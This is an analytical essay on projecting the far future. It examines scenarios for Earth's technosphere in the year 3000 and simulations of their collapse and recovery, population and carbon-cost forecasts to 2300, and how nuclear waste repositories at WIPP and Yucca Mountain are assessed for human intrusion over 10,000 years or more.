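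The check can also let through implausible elements. It compared factors with each other, but no factor covered whether an invention was physically possible, and the team added most of the inventions later, when it filled in the details. In Deus Ex Machina, for example, the AIs explore other stars by travelling faster than light. Haqq-Misra and colleagues list this among developments that could plausibly occur within a thousand years, but a warp drive is at best a possible future. A scenario is no more plausible than its least plausible essential part, but the faster-than-light ships can be removed from this one because the story works without them.

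The carbon dioxide level in Sword of Damocles is harder to explain. The team estimated industrial pollution by scaling up today's in proportion to population and city area, which gave 210 times the present amount. People have added about 140 parts per million of carbon dioxide to the air, and 210 times that would bring the total to about 30,000. Each part per million contains about 2.1 billion tonnes of carbon, so the air would hold some 63,000 billion tonnes, more than four times the carbon in even generous estimates of the world's coal, oil and gas. The team describes the scaling as a simplification for illustration, and a better estimate could leave the rest of the scenario intact. But the scenario is not yet self-consistent, although the team says it is.

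#### Counting scenarios

Haqq-Misra and colleagues describe their scenarios as plausible and make no claim about which are more probable. They add that a feature's frequency in the set is little evidence of how common it would be among real civilisations. Nine of the ten worlds leak radio signals into space, for example, but this does not mean that 90 per cent of technological civilisations would.

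The political factors show why such counts mean so little. Abundance with rule by all accounts for one of the three surviving social combinations (33 per cent), 10 of the 16 compatible candidates (63 per cent) and 5 of the 10 final scenarios (50 per cent). All three percentages come from the same judgements and differ only in the stage at which the count is made.

The team thinks it could extend the method to 10,000 years by allowing for geological change. At 100,000 years it would also have to consider human evolution, and over a million years human needs might no longer be a useful starting point. It would need to reconsider combinations it had ruled out as inconsistent, because those that seem contradictory for the year 3000 might not be in the much more distant future.

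### Which worlds a telescope could detect

The scenarios are useful even without probabilities. In a 2025 follow-up, also called *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, the same three researchers placed each future Earth around a star about 33 light years away and examined which instruments could detect its technology. The Habitable Worlds Observatory, a space telescope that NASA plans to launch in the 2040s, might find signs of technology in eight of the ten scenarios. It could detect carbon dioxide together with nitrogen dioxide, both produced by burning fuel, in seven scenarios and city lights in Transhumanism.

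Technology fills most of the solar system in the Deus Ex Machina and Out of Eden scenarios, but it would be much harder to detect because Earth's air in both is the same as it was before farming began. Detecting it would take a telescope at least 650 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, using the Sun's gravity as a lens to map the planets' surfaces. In Living with the Land and Restoration, the signs of technology would be so faint that only a visiting spacecraft could show whether technology was present.

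These results, even those from unlikely scenarios, can help astronomers see what a search would miss. Haqq-Misra and colleagues warn that the ten scenarios should not be given equal weight and are not a complete set. They have not yet established whether a telescope with the planned six-metre mirror could detect nitrogen dioxide at today's level. The most polluted worlds give the strongest signals, but the estimates of their atmospheres are the doubtful ones.

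### Simulating collapse and recovery

In April 2026 Celia Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis simulated the same ten worlds in another paper titled *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, running each world 200 times over a thousand years in one-year steps. In each active year, technology rises by a fixed amount and a stock of resources R falls by a fixed amount δ. Civilisation collapses when the stock runs out or when a disaster strikes, and the chance of a disaster is a fixed h each year. Civilisation then loses some of its technology and lies dormant for a set number of years, after which the stock refills to a fraction of its original size R₀ and growth resumes. The main result is the duty cycle, the share of the thousand years in which civilisation is active.

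The results of Living with the Land follow directly from its inputs. The civilisation starts with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it collapses after 240 years. It stays dormant for 100 years, recovers 10 per cent of the original stock, or 60 units, and uses that up in 24 years. Six recoveries fit into the remaining time, so civilisation is active for 240 + 6 × 24 = 384 years, or 38 per cent of the total. The 200 runs also gave 38 per cent. The runs differ because the computer varied most inputs slightly at random, by about 5 per cent for the resource figures.

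| Scenario | Starting stock | Used per year | Yearly chance of disaster | Years dormant | Stock recovered | Duty cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Age | 2,400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Transhumanism | 2,500 | 0.1 | 0.05% | 20 | 80% | 99% |
| Deus Ex Machina | 900 | 1.3 | 0 | 70 | 35% | 91% |
| Ouroboros | 800 | 1.3 | 0 | 70 | 35% | 87% |
| Living with the Land | 600 | 2.5 | 0 | 100 | 10% | 38% |

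The Golden Age and Out of Eden could not collapse in any run because Blanco and colleagues set resource use and disasters to zero in both worlds. They acknowledge that the values for collapse and recovery are "not based on empirical observation". They derived these values from the stories and from general ideas about government, for example that societies with widely shared power recover more easily.

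Some of the values fit the stories badly. Living with the Land is a low-impact society of 400 million people with simple tools, yet it uses up its resources faster than any other world, including those with hundreds of billions of people. The 2025 paper described it as a stable society that could last far beyond 3000, but in the simulation it collapses between six and seven times on average. The model also doesn't link technology to resources, so fusion power or asteroid mines don't slow the rate at which a civilisation uses up its stock. The researchers list this among the limitations.

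They then varied one input at a time in the seven worlds that always collapsed. The rate of resource use and the share of the stock recovered usually mattered most, while the chance of disaster mattered most only in Sword of Damocles. They suggest that using fewer resources may be at least as important for avoiding collapse as reducing existential hazards, such as nuclear war or misaligned AI. The comparison understates the hazards, because every collapse in the model ends in recovery. A disaster in the model can stop civilisation for about a century at most, whereas people worry about existential hazards mainly because civilisation might never recover.

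The advice on recovery depends less on the invented numbers. In the model, a society that keeps more of its resources through a collapse stays active for longer, and the researchers connect this to projects such as the Svalbard Global Seed Vault in Norway, which holds more than a million seed samples. Almost any sensible model would support keeping seeds and knowledge safe, but nobody can estimate from these simulations how much a vault would help.

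Even Blanco and colleagues overlook the warning against counting scenarios when they argue that astronomers may have found no other civilisations because most are fragile and often inactive, and cite as support that only two of their ten worlds avoided collapse entirely. Press coverage went further. The headline of Vartan (2026), *A 1,000-Year Simulation Reveals What Could Save Civilization From Collapse*, presents an exploration of assumptions as a discovery. Project Janus' *Press & Interviews*, the team's own list of coverage, includes an article in the Spanish newspaper *El País* with the quotation "Stable utopias are the least likely scenarios" in its headline. The simulations cannot support that claim, because they show what happens in each world once its numbers are fixed, and nobody has estimated how likely any of the ten worlds is.

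## Assigning probabilities across centuries and millennia

The ten worlds of the year 3000 have no assigned probabilities, and neither do the climate scenarios of 2026, which extend to 2500. Some decisions are hard to make without probabilities. American officials who write rules for power plants want to know how much harm a ton of carbon dioxide will do over the next few centuries. Officials who license a nuclear waste site have to judge whether it will stay safe for 10,000 years or longer.

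### World population in 2300

Population is probably the easiest quantity to project far ahead. In *Exploratory Extension of IIASA's World Population Projections*, Lutz and Scherbov call it more predictable than almost any other social or economic trend because it changes slowly. When they wrote, everyone who would be over 25 in 2030 had already been born, but that advantage lasts only a lifetime. Everyone of working age in 2300 will have been born after 2230, so a projection that far ahead rests on assumed birth and death rates.

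The United Nations' *World Population to 2300* (2004) extended the organisation's projections 150 years past their usual limit of 2150, partly so that population would stabilise in at least one scenario. Its medium scenario assumes that fertility in every country falls to 1.85 children per woman, stays below replacement level (about 2.05, just enough for each generation to replace itself) for no more than a century, and then returns to it. It also assumes that life expectancy rises ever more slowly, to between 87 and 106 years by 2300, and that net migration between countries stops in 2050.

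| Scenario | Children per woman in the long run | Population in 2300 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.85 | 2.3 billion |
| Medium | About 2.05 | 9.0 billion |
| High | 2.35 | 36.4 billion |
| Constant fertility | Each country's rate in 1995–2000 | 134 trillion |

A difference of half a child per woman separates a future population of 2 billion from one of 36 billion. At 2.35 children per woman, each generation is about 15 per cent larger than the one before, so the population grows to 2.6 times its size in seven generations, or roughly 210 years. At 1.85 children, each generation is 10 per cent smaller, and the population falls by more than half over the same period.

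The constant-fertility scenario is another projected future that is also preposterous. It would put nearly one person on every square metre of land. If they all used as much energy as the average person does now, they would need more than twice the energy the Earth absorbs from sunlight. The UN's demographers called the result unrealistic and included it only for analysis.

The medium scenario depends on fertility returning to replacement level. Without that return, the demographers explain, the population would inevitably decline in the long run. They admit that they cannot say which fertility level is most likely. The main argument for any level is that another would make the population look too large or too small, and they find this argument unsatisfactory.

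The United Nations report *World Population to 2300* states that its projections "are not forecasts". An essay in the same volume, by Michael Teitelbaum, is titled "Projecting the unknowable: a professional effort sure to be misinterpreted". A United Nations press release then announced that world population "will be around 9 billion in 2300", though it added that this was the medium scenario.

Raftery and Ševčíková (2023), in *Probabilistic population forecasting*, went further and attached probabilities. Since 2015 the UN has used a Bayesian method for its forecasts, which starts with a range of possible birth and death rates, adjusts the range to fit each country's record, and simulates many futures from the result. Raftery and Ševčíková extended this to 2300 by adding expert judgements. They found that population will probably stabilise in the 22nd century and decline in the 23rd, according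 to the Fields Institute's *Very Long-Term Probabilistic Population Projections*, a summary of a talk on the work. Nater (2023), in *Between 2 and 26 billion?*, gives their median for 2300 as 7.5 billion and the likely range as 2 to 26 billion.

The new range is nearly as wide as the gap between the UN's low and high scenarios, but it is more useful because it comes with an estimate of how likely the outcomes are. The UN's high scenario is about 10 billion above the top of the likely range. The experts' contribution matters a good deal because the UN's population estimates begin in 1950, and the forecast extends about four times as far into the future as those estimates go into the past.

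### Income and the price of carbon

Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, used data from 1900 to 2017 to forecast income per person in 113 countries over the next hundred years. They modelled the countries jointly and allowed for "convergence clubs", groups of countries whose incomes tend to draw together. Joint modelling gave narrower ranges than forecasting each country from its own history, but they still describe the uncertainty over a century as very wide.

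The range of forecasts for income per person is wider still by 2300, because growth compounds. If income grows by 1 per cent a year until then, it will be 15 times as high as today. At 2 per cent it will be about 230 times as high, and at 3 per cent about 3,300 times. The horizon is also more than twice as long as the record, so most of the forecast error probably comes from misestimating the trend, as in Farmer and Lafond's model.

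Economists need such forecasts to calculate the social cost of carbon. Brookings' *The social cost of carbon* defines this as an estimate of the economic damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. The US government uses it to decide whether rules on matters such as power plants and fuel economy are worth their cost. Economists simulate two worlds that differ only by the extra ton, then add up the yearly differences in damage, giving later damage less weight. If incomes grow, the world has more to lose, but economists usually also discount damage more heavily when they expect its victims to be rich. The discount rate has a large effect over centuries, since $100 of damage in 2300 counts as 44 cents today at 2 per cent a year but 3 cents at 3 per cent.

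In *The Social Cost of Carbon* (2021), Rennert, Prest and colleagues combined population, income, emissions and discount rates in one set of projections to 2300 for the research institute Resources for the Future. Raftery and Ševčíková were among the co-authors, and the growth paths started from the work of Müller and colleagues. Rennert and colleagues censored the raw growth data, limiting extreme values, and surveyed experts about future growth and emissions. They scored the experts before combining their answers. In this kind of scoring, experts first answer questions whose answers the researchers already know, and those who do well get more weight. The resulting dataset, also titled *The Social Cost of Carbon*, contains 10,000 simulated futures.

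### Extinction, collapse and new technology

The 2004 UN projections leave out disasters, although the demographers write that wars, epidemics and environmental emergencies have been the main source of error in past projections for individual countries and will undoubtedly interrupt future trends. They did model HIV/AIDS, but assumed that transmission would slow from 2010.

The statistical forecasts allow for disasters of the kind their data contain. Between 1900 and 2017 there were two world wars, an influenza pandemic and the Great Depression, so a model based on those years can produce bad decades. But world output recovered from each of them. The period contains no permanent worldwide collapse, so the data can't show how likely one is. It also contains no change as large as the Industrial Revolution, which was well under way by 1900. A forecaster in 1700 who had used the same method on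 the previous century would have expected almost no growth and assigned a tiny probability to the growth of the next three centuries.

Surveying experts is one way to include such possibilities. An expert who fears a great war or expects a new industrial revolution can widen the range for growth accordingly. But the experts are still estimating growth rates, which cannot represent extinction. If the chance of extinction by 2300 were 1 per cent, about 100 of the 10,000 simulated futures should contain no people. The lower end of the population range, 2 billion, results from low birth rates.

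For carbon pricing, extinction is fairly easy to add, because an extra ton of emissions does no economic damage to a world without people. If the chance of extinction were 0.1 per cent a year, humanity would have a 76 per cent chance of surviving until 2300, so damage in that year should count for about a quarter less. That is almost the same as adding 0.1 percentage points to the discount rate, as the economist Nicholas Stern did in a 2006 review for the British government. Collapse is harder to handle, because survivors would have less property to lose but might suffer far more from each failed harvest. It is unclear whether including collapse should raise or lower the estimated damage, so leaving it out of a forecast is a more serious omission than leaving out extinction.

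### Dropping the least likely events

Nuclear waste stays dangerous for much longer than 300 years. The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) holds waste from American nuclear weapons in a layer of salt 655 metres below New Mexico. Under a 1985 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) standard, the Department of Energy had to estimate how much radioactive material might escape within 10,000 years.

Nobody can analyse every event that might happen in 10,000 years, so the EPA's guidance let analysts ignore any with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in that time, which works out at one in 100 million a year. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2001) sets the same annual threshold for a second site, meant for spent fuel from power stations and other highly radioactive waste. By common estimates, an asteroid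 as large as the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs strikes the Earth about once every 100 million years.

The EPA originally required Yucca Mountain to meet its limits for 10,000 years as well. A federal court ruled that this period conflicted with the findings of the US National Academies, and EPA (2008) extended it to a million years but did not change the screening threshold. Over a million years, an event just below the threshold has almost a 1 per cent chance of happening, and with ten such events there is nearly a 10 per cent chance that at least one will happen. The rule partly compensates by requiring analysts to consider earthquakes, volcanic eruptions, climate change and corrosion throughout the longer period.

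The threshold can also determine whether analysts must consider an event whose probability is close to it. Geologists working for the department put the chance of a volcano breaking into the repository at a little under two in 100 million a year. If their estimate had been half as high, analysts could have left this possibility out of the assessment.

Screening works reasonably well for volcanoes and earthquakes, because rocks preserve a record of them over millions of years. There is no comparable record of people drilling into the ground without knowing what lies there. Earlier calculations had found that an undisturbed WIPP would contain its waste for 50,000 years, so human intrusion was the main remaining danger.

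### Sixteen experts on the next 10,000 years

In 1990 Sandia National Laboratories, which assessed WIPP for the department, set out to estimate the chance of intrusion by asking experts. *Expert Judgment on Inadvertent Human Intrusion into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (Hora, von Winterfeldt and Trauth, 1991) describes the process. Sandia collected 126 nominations, and three professors chose 16 of the 70 people who expressed interest. The 16 worked in four teams named after where their members lived: Boston, Southwest, Washington A and Washington B. The members included physicists, lawyers, a sociologist, a historian and a geographer. The futurist Theodore Gordon, who later helped write the Millennium Project's scenarios for the year 3000, took part, as did Gregory Benford, a physicist and science fiction writer.

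The experts toured the site and received training in judging probabilities. Each then spent about two weeks on the problem over the next two months. At a second meeting, specialists questioned the teams to obtain their estimates.

Each team imagined the future in its own way:

- The Southwest team described five futures, in which technical knowledge grows, declines, falls and recovers, or stands still, or in which the area comes under a different government.
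- Washington A built its four around the use of natural resources: present trends, a huge increase, a breakdown through war or political change, and a stable world that recycles.
- Washington B combined different levels of wealth and technology, resource prices, climate and government control.
- The Boston team started from ways of breaking into the repository and worked backwards to the societies that might do it. It also wrote detailed stories, including one about a society dominated by people who reject science and another in which New Mexico leaves the United States and joins Mexico.

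The teams that judged technology directly put the probability of a more advanced future between 50 and 90 per cent. They had much less faith in governments. The Southwest team gave the United States a 0.1 per cent chance of controlling the site for the whole 10,000 years. That is rather generous, because if the yearly chance of losing control is constant, it implies an even chance that American control will last a thousand years, and few states have lasted that long. Washington B gave a one in three chance of "prudent and effective" government control in the distant future, but it did not require the government to be American.

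The teams turned such judgements into a chance of intrusion by breaking the problem into parts. For oil and gas, the Boston team's judgements implied an average of 0.86 boreholes per square mile in the first 300 years after guards leave the site, and none after that. The repository covers about 0.2 square miles, and waste lies under 22 per cent of it. The expected number of boreholes that hit waste is therefore 0.86 × 0.2 × 0.22, or 0.038, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^−0.038, or 3.7 per cent. The table gives some of the results.

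| Team | Type of intrusion | Chance of at least one in 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | Drilling for oil and gas | 3.7% |
| Boston | Archaeological digs | 3.2% |
| Southwest | Drilling and excavation | 6.9% |
| Southwest | Mining | 0.9% |
| Washington A | Exploring for and extracting resources | 20.2% |
| Washington A | Tunnelling and digging by machines | 15.8% |
| Washington B | Drilling for oil and gas | 1.0% |
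| Washington B | Archaeological and scientific digs | 3.0% |

The figures are hard to compare because the teams defined the types of intrusion differently, and Hora and colleagues refused to average them. Their summary also gives the total for the Southwest and Washington A teams as between 0.95 and 7 per cent, which does not fit the 20 per cent in their own table. Three members of one team separately estimated the chance that somebody would drill into the waste while disposing of liquids underground, and their answers were 1, 29 and 82 per cent. They gave no reasons, and Hora and colleagues trusted these answers less than the others.

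The Boston estimate for oil and gas depends mostly on the panel's judgement, based on its view of history, that drilling will stop. If drilling continued at the same rate for 10,000 years, the chance of hitting waste would be 72 per cent instead of 3.7 per cent. The EPA's guidance allowed analysts to assume no more than 30 boreholes per square kilometre over that period, and at that maximum the chance is 97 per cent.

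Hora and colleagues thought the qualitative findings were more valuable than the numbers. For example, the experts pointed out that half-remembered warnings may be worse than none, since people who know only that something is buried may dig for it. Two of the four teams recommended considering the option of leaving the site unmarked. Sandia used the findings to brief a second panel on marker design. According to *A method for specifying a human intrusion rate for performance assessments*, experts also judged how long the markers would survive and whether they would keep drillers away.

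### Fixing society by rule

*Technical Bases for Yucca Mountain Standards*, a 1995 report by a National Academies committee, concluded that there is no scientifically supportable way to predict the probability that people will break into a nuclear waste repository over 10,000 years. It recommended that regulators instead specify a typical intrusion and assess how well the repository would withstand it.

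The Yucca Mountain rule follows that approach. The department has to assume that someone looking for water drills a single borehole through a decayed waste container and into the water below, using today's methods, and does not seal it properly. Analysts work out the earliest date at which a container would have decayed enough for drillers to go through it without noticing, then calculate the radiation dose to a person living nearby, without considering how likely the drilling is. The limit is 0.15 millisieverts a year for the first 10,000 years and 1 millisievert a year after that. The average American receives about three millisieverts a year from natural sources.

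The rule also holds the rest of society constant. According to the Code of Federal Regulations, the department "should not project changes in society, the biosphere (other than climate), human biology", or knowledge and technology, and must assume that all these stay as they were when it applied for a licence in 2008. For up to a million years, the person who might receive the dose is assumed to eat and live like the present residents of Amargosa Valley, a small town in Nevada, and to drink two litres of well water a day. The calculations must, however, let geology, groundwater and climate change. The Southwest team had described a similar future, in which knowledge stands still, and it was the only one of the team's five futures to which they did not assign a probability.

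In 1996 the EPA made a similar rule for WIPP, requiring the department to assume that society would not change and that drilling would continue at the surrounding region's average rate over the previous hundred years. The department could therefore no longer use the Boston team's expectation that drilling would end within a few centuries.

The main argument for such rules is that they let somebody reach a decision. Engineers at a licensing hearing can test samples of a metal when they disagree about how fast it corrodes, but no evidence could settle a dispute about the government of Nevada in the year 9000. Without a rule, each side could also pick the future that suits it. The department could argue that medicine will have made radiation harmless, a possibility several of the panel's experts raised. Opponents could argue that civilisation will collapse and people will dig up the containers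 for scrap metal. The three experts who answered 1, 29 and 82 per cent were all qualified, so a licence that depended on such a number would depend on who happened to be on the panel.

However, the rule assumes that Amargosa Valley will have the same diet and the same drilling rigs in a million years. This is almost certainly wrong, and how society will change is the hardest question. The calculated dose is therefore what people would receive if society never changed, but the rule's standard of proof, "reasonable expectation", makes it easy to mistake the result for a forecast. The choice of a single borehole is also arbitrary, and the rule gives the department no reason to study whether a different design would attract fewer drillers or withstand more drilling.

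The assumption is also hard to reconcile with the main argument for burying waste deep underground. Hora and colleagues concluded that governments are not stable enough to guarantee control of the waste for as long as it remains dangerous. If society really stayed as it is, guards could watch over the containers on the surface forever, at much less expense. Assuming a constant society can help to choose between two underground sites, but it would bias any comparison between burial and surface storage.

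The arguments for a rule justify keeping it for licensing, where both sides need a test they can prepare for, but they don't justify calculating only the prescribed case. Regulators could also require dose calculations for a few other societies, such as one that drills ten times as often or one that has forgotten what radiation is, and publish the results without making the licence depend on them.
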